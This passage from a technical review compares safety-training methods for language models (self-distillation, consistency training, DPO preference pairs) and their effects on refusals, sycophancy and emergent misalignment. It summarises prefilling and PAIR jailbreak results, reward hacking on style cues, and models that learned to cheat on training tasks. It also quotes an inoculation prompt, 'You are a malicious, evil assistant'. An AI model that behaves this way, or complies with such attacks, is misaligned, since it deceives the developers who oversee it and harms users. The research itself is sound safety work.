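Fu and colleagues argue that fresh answers help because safety depends on a few early tokens. They took 500 responses that the untrained Qwen3 0.6B gave to harmful prompts and measured how far its token probabilities diverged from those of the teacher with its refusal instruction. The divergence peaked in the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty. It was especially large at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly".

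They then repeated the measurement with the trained models. After SFT on fixed answers, the student still differed from the teacher throughout the response, including at the early tokens. The difference was smaller after OPSA. They attribute this to SFT giving every token in an answer the same weight, so the few that determine whether the model refuses or complies have little influence.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. OPSA trains the student to reduce almost exactly this divergence, so it should score well on this measure. SFT also doesn't update the student equally on every token, because the update is small when the student already assigns high probability to the correct token.

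Prefilling, an attack that writes the start of the model's reasoning for it, is a more independent test. The inserted text committed the model to giving "clear instructions". OPSA had a lower attack success rate than SFT on fixed answers for all five models. The rate was 3.6% with OPSA and 14.3% with SFT for R1-Distill 1.5B, and 0.4% and 8.2% for R1-Distill 8B. This would be expected if students learn to abandon a harmful response by practicing on their own prefixes.

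However, PAIR attacks, in which another model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers, succeeded more often after OPSA than after SFT on three of the five models. On Qwen3 0.6B, the ASR was 33.8% after OPSA and 25.8% after SFT.

### Keeping answers consistent

Sometimes a model behaves well on a plain request and badly when the user adds something to it. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use the plain version to train the model on the altered one. In their method, OPCT, the student answers the altered prompt x̃, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain prompt x grades each token. The penalty for a token yₜ is

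log π(yₜ | x̃, y₍<t₎) − log π₀(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎).

Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer, C, to a multiple-choice question. If the student gives C a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy, whose prompt omits the suggestion, gives it 0.1, the penalty is log 6, or 1.79, and training makes C less likely. The average penalty over the student's samples estimates the reverse KL.

The SFT baseline trains on the frozen copy's answers to the plain prompts, collected once before training. Both methods learn from the same model, so the comparison is between fresh and fixed data, not between a model's own data and another model's.

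Han and colleagues tested jailbreak resistance and sycophancy, which here means the tendency to choose a wrong answer that the user suggests. For the jailbreak test, they trained an attacking model against each target and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests. Lower numbers are better.

| Test and model | Before | SFT on fixed answers | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen3 8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% |
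| Sycophancy, Nemotron 30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| Sycophancy, gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| Jailbreaks, Qwen3 4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks, Qwen3 8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the sycophantic answers are mistakes the model would have made without the user's suggestion. Subtracting these mistakes makes OPCT's advantage larger. On Qwen3 8B, for example, the suggestion raised the rate of the wrong answer by 10.3 points before training, 6.6 after SFT and 2.5 after OPCT.

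SFT and OPCT did about equally well against fixed jailbreak prompts, with attack success rates between 0% and 4.1%. A large difference appeared only against the trained attacker, so a developer who tested only the fixed prompts would have missed it.

On gpt-oss-20b, OPCT did not beat SFT even against the trained attacker. But SFT cut the model's score on MATH-500, a math benchmark, from 90.6% to 6.8%, while the score after OPCT was 88.4%. The SFT model's perfect ASR may therefore partly reflect an inability to give useful answers of any kind.

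It's unclear how much of this damage came from using fixed answers. In the jailbreak experiments, Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for OPCT, and a high learning rate can itself cause forgetting, as in Joshi and colleagues' SFT runs. Jailbreak training with OPCT also did damage, lowering Qwen3 8B's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 57.1% to 37.9%. SFT lowered it to 16.7%.

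A third experiment tested safety warnings. For example, if someone asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, the model should mention the choking risk. During training, only the frozen copy, not the student, received the relevant safety fact. The training facts covered areas such as medicines and chemicals, while the test covered animals, children and the outdoors. OPCT did better than SFT on two of the three models and matched it on the third. OPCT also made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more harmless questions, lowering its score for answering them from 0.89 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

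### When borrowed answers work

Safety data written by another model can also come close to the best self-distillation results. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a model on a written safety policy. For SFT, a stronger model wrote safe answers that followed the policy. For on-policy self-distillation, a frozen copy of the student was given the policy and graded the student's own answers. The table gives percentages before training / after SFT / after self-distillation.

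| Student | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.3 / 5.6 / 4.7 | 92.0 / 73.2 / 90.0 | 24.7 / 21.3 / 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5 / 8.0 / 7.0 | 94.4 / 81.6 / 88.8 | 43.8 / 38.0 / 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.9 / 3.7 / 3.0 | 96.4 / 80.0 / 90.4 | 51.8 / 46.7 / 52.1 |

SFT on other models' answers achieved at least 93% of self-distillation's reduction in harmful answers. Its main drawback was that it made the students less useful. They refused many more harmless prompts and lost 3 to 6 points of general ability.

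STAR-1 also reduced the failure rate of every student in *ThinkSafe*'s tests. The other two borrowed datasets, o1-mini's multilingual answers and SafeChain, eroded safety in some cases, but they also made some students safer in some experiments. Training on safety data written by another model therefore does not by itself erode safety. The more common drawbacks of such data are a smaller gain in safety, weaker reasoning or more refusals of harmless requests.

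## Preference pairs that mix answers from several models

Preference training adds examples of bad answers, which supervised fine-tuning on safe answers lacks. Each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one, and training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The two answers can come from different models, and the model in training can then tell them apart by differences unrelated to safety.

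### How DPO learns from a fixed dataset

A widely used method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy π* under RL with a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward r:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

DPO also assumes that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, so nobody can compute it in practice, but it is the same for both answers and cancels in the subtraction. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

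L = −E log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)]).

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one, and E is the average over the pairs in the dataset. As before, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The expression inside σ is called the margin.

The DPO loss needs only the probabilities that two models assign to stored text, so the model doesn't have to write anything during training, and the data are off-policy from the first update on. Rafailov and colleagues propose sampling both answers from the starting model and having people label them. For developers who reuse a published dataset instead, they recommend first fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers, to reduce the mismatch between the model and the data.

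The margin starts at 0, where the loss is log 2, or 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.01 when the margin reaches 4.6. With β = 0.1 and two 200-token answers, the model can reach that margin by making each chosen token about 12% more likely and each rejected token about 11% less likely, so a slight but consistent change in wording is enough. Each pair's influence on the update is proportional to σ(−margin), which drops from 0.5 to 0.01 as the margin grows from 0 to 4.6, so the model learns almost nothing more from a pair it has already separated.

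A low loss is also weak evidence of how a policy treats answers outside the dataset. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The dataset prefers the first answer to the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has the lowest possible loss, even though nobody judged the third answer.

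### Seven ways to make safety pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how the source of the answers affects training. They first fine-tuned six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then made preference pairs in seven ways for 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and trained each model on each of the seven resulting sets with DPO.

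In three of the methods, the model's own answer was always the rejected one. In three others, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) picked the best and worst answers from a group. The last method used the dataset's original pairs with human labels. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 each model's answers to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rates (ASR) for three of the models.

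| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the six | 26% | 17% | 40% |
| Best from all 11 models | Worst from the 11 | 30% | 5% | 39% |
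| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Other answer from the dataset | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of its own | 16% | 3% | 29% |

Pairs made only from each model's own answers gave the lowest ASR for all six models. Wang and colleagues found the same with 10,000 prompts from a second safety dataset.

They call the effect specific to safety, because the average score on five general benchmarks differed by at most two points between methods. But they ran those benchmarks on models trained with pairs from general prompts, so the scores don't show how the safety pairs affected ability. The averages also hide larger differences on individual benchmarks. Mistral v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, compared with 47% after training on the original pairs, but a higher score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, offset the difference.

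### Learning to recognize the author

Wang and colleagues attribute the high attack success rates to reward hacking, in which a model improves its training score without learning what the score is supposed to measure. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when the chosen answers came from GPT-4o, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high when the chosen and rejected answers both came from the model itself. The researchers also trained a linear classifier, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Its scores for GPT-4o's answers and the model's own had almost no overlap, while its scores for the model's own best and worst answers overlapped much more. A model trained on the GPT-4o pairs could therefore reduce its loss by writing slightly more like GPT-4o, regardless of how it handled harmful requests.

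Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this shortcut in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Suppose one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, and some irrelevant feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share p_c of the first model's answers and p_r of the second's. Someone who guesses the label from this feature alone, and flips a coin when it doesn't distinguish the answers, is right with probability

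1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2.

If the shares are 80% and 10%, the guess is right 85% of the time. If the same model writes both answers, the shares are equal before labeling, so the feature helps only if the labeler likes lists. In a pool of models, most models write some chosen and some rejected answers, so their habits partly cancel out.

These habits can be very easy to detect. Curci and colleagues paired a larger model's answers to school math problems with a smaller model's, and described each answer by 11 formatting features, such as bold text. A linear classifier using only these features ranked a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

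DPO can also amplify a small stylistic difference far beyond anything in the data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 bold sections on average before training. After DPO on chosen answers with three sections and rejected answers with two, it wrote 81.1. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers, it wrote 1.1.

The theory fits the sudden drop in loss. According to *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a consistent difference in style between chosen and rejected answers affects the model from the first update. In that update every pair has the same weight, so a difference that recurs in thousands of pairs adds up, while differences particular to one prompt may cancel. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) points out that collecting more pairs from the same sources does not help, because the style still predicts the label. One remedy is to add pairs of equally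 good answers in different styles and label them at random.

But nobody has identified which features the safety-trained models learned. Wang and colleagues tried three controls on the pairs that combined a human-preferred answer with one of the model's own. Without the controls, the ASR was 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average length of chosen and rejected answers, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, all three differences could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that subtler features must be responsible.

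Separability isn't necessarily a flaw either. If every chosen answer were a refusal and every rejected answer were compliant, a linear classifier could separate them perfectly using the difference the model was supposed to learn. When Wang and colleagues plotted ASR against the classifier's loss, the safest models came from datasets that were moderately hard to separate. They suggest that in the hardest datasets, chosen and rejected answers differ too little in safety to teach the model much. But the datasets also differ in who labeled them and how good the answers are, so the plot can't show that separability causes the harm.

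### Labels by source and labels by quality

A simpler explanation is that many of the labels were wrong. The three worst methods treated the model's own answer as the rejected one, even if it was the safer of the two. All six models already had safety training, so some of those rejected answers were presumably refusals, which DPO made less likely. Some of the human-preferred answers may also have been harmful. As Xu and colleagues describe, SafeRLHF rates each answer as safe or unsafe and also compares the two, and the preferred answer may only be the less harmful of two unsafe ones.

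Low-quality answers from the other models are a less likely cause. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers, and GPT-4o probably wrote better answers than the small models did.

The fairest comparison is between the methods in which a reward model picked both answers. Averaged over the six models, the ASR was 22% with the pool of all 11 models and 14% with the model's own answers alone. It was 54% with GPT-4o's answers against the model's own. The pool also included GPT-4o, so other models' answers did far less damage when the label depended on a score and not on the author. Wang and colleagues also describe a version in which the reward model labels GPT-4o's answers and the model's own, which would isolate the effect of the labels, but they report no results for it.

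The remaining 8 points might be a real advantage of self-generated data, since all six models did better with their own answers than with answers from the 11-model pool. But with 100 requests, only the differences for the two Llama models (14 and 15 points) are clearly larger than chance would produce. Even in the pooled data, an answer's source can predict its label, because strong models probably wrote more of the chosen answers and weak models more of the rejected ones.

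The ranking also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a second ASR based on refusal phrases, and by that measure training on the 11-model pool did better than training on the model's own answers for five of the six models and tied on the sixth. For Mistral v0.3, this ASR was 12% with the pool and 68% with its own answers, while the ASR based on GPT-4o's ratings was 5% and 3%. I would trust GPT-4o more here. It gave the self-trained Mistral's answers an average harm score of 1.30 out of 5, so most were apparently harmless even though they lacked a stock refusal. Still, the claim that a model's own answers work best depends on GPT-4o's ratings alone.

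Training details can affect safety as much as the source of the answers does. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), a Mistral 7B model gave unsafe answers to 54.8% of AdvBench requests after DPO on a version of SafeRLHF. The rate was 17.9% with the same dataset and a DPO variant designed to improve the openings of answers.

Wang and colleagues don't report the ASR before DPO, so their results can't show whether DPO eroded safety or produced a smaller gain in it. The starting score would also help test the two explanations, because the model should end up about as safe as it began if it learned only GPT-4o's style, but less safe if it learned to avoid its own refusals.

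### Later results for and against

Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, had a similar experience with a small chat model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote when its system prompt told it to refuse, using each as the chosen answer in safety training. The rejected answer was the model's ordinary response. The human refusals were improbable under the model, and training on them caused forgetting and too many refusals, while training on the model's own refusals caused neither problem. The report gives no figures. In its one example, the human refusal is a bare apology, whereas the model's own explains the danger and suggests a safe alternative, so the content of the refusals may have mattered as well as who wrote them. Wang and colleagues found the opposite problem, with the model refusing too little.

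Other evidence suggests that taking preference pairs from a fixed pair of models can limit general ability as well as safety. When Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on answers from many models, ranked by a judge, its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. With pairs from one larger and one smaller model, it fell by 0.1 points. With no judge in either case, answers from nine models gave better results than single pairs for three of the four other models they tested. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a pool of models does better than a fixed pair.

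For general helpfulness, a model's own answers are not always better training data than other models' answers. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used one preference model to label both kinds, so the labeling did not differ. The table gives the change in win rate on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark, after one round of DPO.

| Model | Other models' answers | Own answers |
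|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Whether a model gains more from its own answers or from other models' answers can change during training. After one round of training on other models' answers, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own answers, but only 3.0 from a second round on the others'. Sun and colleagues, who did not measure safety, suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and later benefits more from good examples close to its own writing.

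DPO can also fail with self-generated pairs. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe three failed attempts to teach refusal to small Brazilian Portuguese models in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. Two used pairs from other sources, and one used the model's own refusals and harmful answers. The model trained on its own pairs learned to rank almost every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

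One reason this can happen is that DPO rewards a change in an answer's probability, even if the answer remains very unlikely. In that run, the chosen refusals became about 4,900 times as likely on average. A refusal with an initial probability of one in a billion would still appear only about five times in a million. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the refusal itself, and it worked where DPO had failed. After fine-tuning on refusals mixed with harmless examples, the second version of the model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, up from about 1–3%.

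## Preference pairs sampled once from the model itself

If the model being trained writes both answers in a pair, the preferred answer can't be identified by its author's style. But a model that already behaves well will often write two good answers, and preference training still has to make one of them less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse unsafe requests, using answer pairs that each model had written itself. Both models ended up refusing less often.

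### Refusal training that lowered refusal rates

The researchers took 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench and set 15% of them aside for testing. Before training, each model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model labeled every answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the preferred one. Each model then trained once on its roughly 370 pairs.

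| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Change in log probability of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

These refusal rates are for the training requests, but the rates on the test requests fell by similar amounts, a clear erosion of safety constraints. Llama at first refused, in both of its answers, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

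Choosing at random between two answers of the same kind gave similar results, so the reward model's rankings don't explain the drop in refusals. The drop isn't specific to DPO either, since it also occurred with IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one.

The last column shows that even the chosen answers became much less likely. For a 100-token answer, a change of −48.1 means each token became about 38% less likely on average.

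### How a chosen answer can become less likely

Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. It can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. Suppose a model gives each of two refusals a probability of 10%, and training lowers the chosen one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The chosen refusal is now 50 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen, but 14.9 percentage points of probability have gone to other answers.

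In the refusal experiment, the displacement works as follows:

1. The model already refuses most of the requests, so for over 70% of them both answers are refusals.
2. DPO has to separate the two refusals, even though they may differ only in wording.
3. The model represents them with similar internal vectors, so pushing one down also pushes down the other.
4. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so other answers become more likely, including answers that comply.

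### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

The effect also appears with one-word answers. Razin and colleagues asked small models whether they agreed with a statement, then trained them on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". In some runs, the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

A small example shows how this can happen. A language model turns the prompt into a vector h and also has a vector for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with h, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose there are only three tokens, and that the first coordinate measures how negative a word is and the second how mild:

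No = (2, 1), Never = (3, −1), Yes = (−2, 1).

Training widens the gap between "No" and "Never" fastest by moving h in the direction

No − Never = (−1, 2).

This direction has a dot product of 0 with "No", −5 with "Never" and 4 with "Yes", so moving h along it leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" and raises the score of "Yes". Each step in the table moves h by half of this vector, and the loss uses β = 0.1.

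| | Start | After one move | After two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | (0.5, 2) | (0, 3) | (−0.5, 4) |
| No | 85.8% | 49.9% | 11.9% |
| Never | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| Yes | 11.6% | 49.9% | 88.1% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The loss falls at every step while the model changes its answer from "No" to "Yes". "No" and "Never" are both negative, so subtracting "Never" from "No" removes most of what they have in common. This leaves mostly mildness, which "Yes" shares with "No".

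Real models have this geometry too. In Gemma 2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it, so moving h along the difference has little effect on "No" itself.

The example keeps the token vectors fixed, but real training also changes them, which pushes the probability of "No" back up. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token loses probability only if the similarity between the two tokens and the effect of other tokens together outweigh this upward push.

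The reversal was also less common and shorter-lived than the example suggests. In OLMo 1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average after five training steps, and it rose in all eight runs where the loss fell steadily. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to other spellings of "no". In Gemma 2B, forms of "yes" were among the biggest gainers in only a few of ten runs.

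### Filtering out pairs that are too similar

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. Let a⁺ be the average of these vectors over the chosen answer and a⁻ the average over the rejected one. The version they used for filtering is

score = a⁺ · a⁻ − ‖a⁺‖².

Suppose the chosen refusal has the average vector (3, 1). If the rejected answer is another refusal, with vector (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If the rejected answer is compliant, with vector (1, 3), the score is 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score predicts more displacement.

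The theory gives each pair of token positions its own weight, and the score simplifies this by setting every weight to 1. It still worked well on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 preference pairs, the chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this drop.

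They then repeated the refusal training with only the 5% of pairs that had the lowest scores, which mostly contained one refusal and one non-refusal. This prevented the drop in refusals and raised refusal rates more than keeping all the pairs and adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more.

The filtered run was also much shorter. It used 5 percent of the 370 pairs, or about 18, which is less than one batch of 32. The full dataset fills about 12 batches. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, and both kinds lowered refusal rates, as the full dataset had.

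Displacement still occurred after filtering. The log probability of the chosen answers fell by 45.7 for Gemma and 27.7 for Llama, so the lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. A developer who tracked only the probability of the chosen answers would have missed the difference between this harmless displacement and the harmful kind.

Pairs built from existing answers by many models worked better than the unfiltered pairs. For each of the same requests, the researchers took a refusal and a non-refusal from a human-labeled collection of these answers. Training on these pairs made the chosen answers more likely and did not erode refusals. The lower learning rate, a fifth of that used for the models' own pairs, may have helped, but every pair from the collection also contrasted refusing with complying, which most of the models' own pairs did not.

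This helps explain why Wang and colleagues, in the previous section, got their safest models from self-generated pairs. They used the best and worst of a group of answers, which are more likely to differ than two random ones. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, two answers include both a refusal and a non-refusal 32% of the time, and eight answers do so 83% of the time. Li and colleagues used a system prompt to draw refusals from Bilibili's model, and these contrast with its ordinary answers in a similar way. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) proposes choosing answers that are safe, natural and helpful, so the model does not learn refusal as a narrow, unusual behavior.

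### Would fresh pairs avoid the problem?

The age of the pairs is unlikely to be the main cause. Each model made a single pass over the pairs in about 12 updates, so no pair was more than about 11 updates old when the model trained on it, and the first batch was fully on-policy. Also, in the theory, the change at a given moment of training depends on how similar the two answers are, not on when the model wrote them, so two fresh refusals would have the same effect as two old ones.

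Resampling could still limit the damage. Once a model starts complying with a request, new pairs for that request would more often contain one refusal and one non-refusal, and the label would favor the refusal. A fixed dataset can't provide this correction, just as a fixed log can't correct a simulated agent's cost estimates.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives another reason to expect fresh pairs to help. When training lowers the probability of an answer that is already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to whatever was already most likely. Fresh rejected answers are rarely that unlikely, so this effect should be weaker. But the rejected answers in the refusal experiment came from nearly the same model, and refusals still fell.

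GRPO is an RL algorithm that samples several new answers for each prompt, so it can be used to test whether training on fresh answers is enough to make correct ones more likely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) had three small models write eight answers to each math question. They made one GRPO update per question, starting each time from the original model, and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. For some questions it barely rose or even fell, although the model had just written the answers. When they stopped penalizing wrong answers, the probability of the correct ones often rose several times as much.

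The problem was worst when the wrong answers were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that use search tools. Wrong answers are still useful. In Deng and colleagues' tests, training on correct answers alone gave 1.3% lower average performance than GRPO.

If GRPO rewarded every refusal in a group equally, each would match the group's average score, and none would become more or less likely. DPO requires one answer in each pair to be labeled as preferred, even if both are equally safe. In this case GRPO's scoring rule protects the safety constraint, which fresh sampling alone would not do.

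### Evidence from repeated preference training

Iterated DPO replaces the training pairs each round. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes how the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a preference model picks the best and worst, and the model trains on those pairs before writing new answers.

Xu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on safety. On SafeRLHF, a model trained by ordinary DPO on the dataset's own pairs gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. PPO, which trains on fresh answers, reached 99.5%. Iterated DPO was about as safe as PPO, though much less helpful.

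But iterated DPO changed who wrote the answers and who labeled them, as well as how recently they were sampled. Xu and colleagues also made ordinary DPO safer without sampling new answers. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers first raised the safety rate by 16.4 points. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe also raised it substantially. This fits the explanation that pairs of similar answers make the model less safe, but the filtering also removed pairs whose chosen answer was unsafe.

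Most other comparisons measure general quality. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which collecting new pairs each round worked much better than using a fixed set, and one in which refreshing the data occasionally could work better than using fully fresh data. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes online DPO on SafeRLHF but measures reward scores and win rates, not refusals. Nobody appears to have repeated Razin and colleagues' refusal training while resampling the pairs, so it is unknown how much resampling would have helped.

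Resampling may not help every model. Menezes and colleagues trained a small Portuguese model on its own preference pairs, and it still complied with harmful requests after two rounds of DPO. It had refused hardly any such requests to begin with, so its compliance did not come from a weakening of safety constraints.

### When a model's own pairs help

For general chat quality, the best source of preference pairs can change during training. Varied answers help most in the early stage, which Sun and colleagues call preference injection, and high-quality answers help most in the later stage, which they call preference fine-tuning.

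They added a third dataset for Zephyr 7B, with answers written by Llama 3 8B, to separate the effect of these qualities from the effect of who wrote the answers. Llama's answers were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. The table shows the gain in win rate on AlpacaEval, in percentage points. Zephyr had trained on UltraFeedback's answers before the second round.

| Source of both answers | First round | Second round |
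|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.6 | +12.5 |

Llama's answers were off-policy, but their effect was closer to that of Zephyr's own answers than to that of UltraFeedback's. Variety and quality therefore seem to explain much of the difference between the stages. Zephyr's own answers still did better than Llama's in the second round, so on-policy answers may have some additional benefit.

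Sun and colleagues also propose a test for which stage a model is in. A preference model compares the model's answers with UltraFeedback's answers to the same prompts. If the model's own answers win more than half the time, it should train on them. Before any preference training, the models' own answers won 62% of comparisons for Llama 3 8B, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. Across these three models and two rounds, the test picked the better source in eight of nine cases. The exception was Zephyr after a first round on its own answers, when it gained 8.5 points from training on UltraFeedback's answers and 5.5 from training on its own.

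Two other models fit the pattern. Qwen2.5 1.5B gained 1.8 points from UltraFeedback's answers and lost 0.6 with its own. Pythia 6.9B lost 0.5 points with UltraFeedback's answers and 0.8 with its own. A second round with new pairs could keep helping a stronger model. Using its own answers in both rounds, Llama 3 raised its win rate from 24.6% to 34.0% and then to 44.5%.

Results with SLiC-HF, another preference loss, were mostly similar, with one large exception. When Llama 3 was trained first on UltraFeedback's answers and then on its own, as the test indicated, its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% in the second round. With DPO, the same sequence raised its win rate to 40.6%.

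Sun and colleagues' test compares a model's answers with other models' answers, but not the model's own answers with each other. A model could pass easily and still write two refusals to most unsafe requests. Pairs of refusals like these lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

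## Flawed training data from the same model and from a different one

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on bad examples of one narrow kind starts to behave badly in many other areas. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts, although the training data contained only code.

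Some of the researchers who discovered this effect in 2025 later tested whether it matters where the bad examples came from. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked each trained model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each question. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Two models with the same rate of misaligned answers may still behave badly in entirely different ways, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out.

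Misalignment is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured the distance between test questions and training data in the original model's internal activations, and found an average correlation of −0.73 between that distance and bad behavior. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), the kind of task matters more than the topic. Training on bad medical advice therefore tends to affect a model's financial advice more than its medical summaries.

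Training answers don't have to be deliberately bad to cause broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. Part of the effect may therefore be ordinary forgetting of safety training. The amount of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that the misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and that stopping early eliminated it while keeping 93% of the task performance on average.

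### An instruction that accounts for the bad answers

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behavior or makes it acceptable, then omits it when people use the model. If the training data contains insecure code, the instruction might be "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This is meant to teach the model to write insecure code only when it sees the instruction.

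Inoculation can work well in standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that inoculated models scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. But Anthropic notes that developers have to know the bad behavior in advance, and that inoculation sometimes made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests.

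These results have another possible explanation. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that any consistent difference between training and test prompts, such as a fixed system prompt, can make a model learn a behavior only for the training prompts. If so, the instruction's meaning might not matter.

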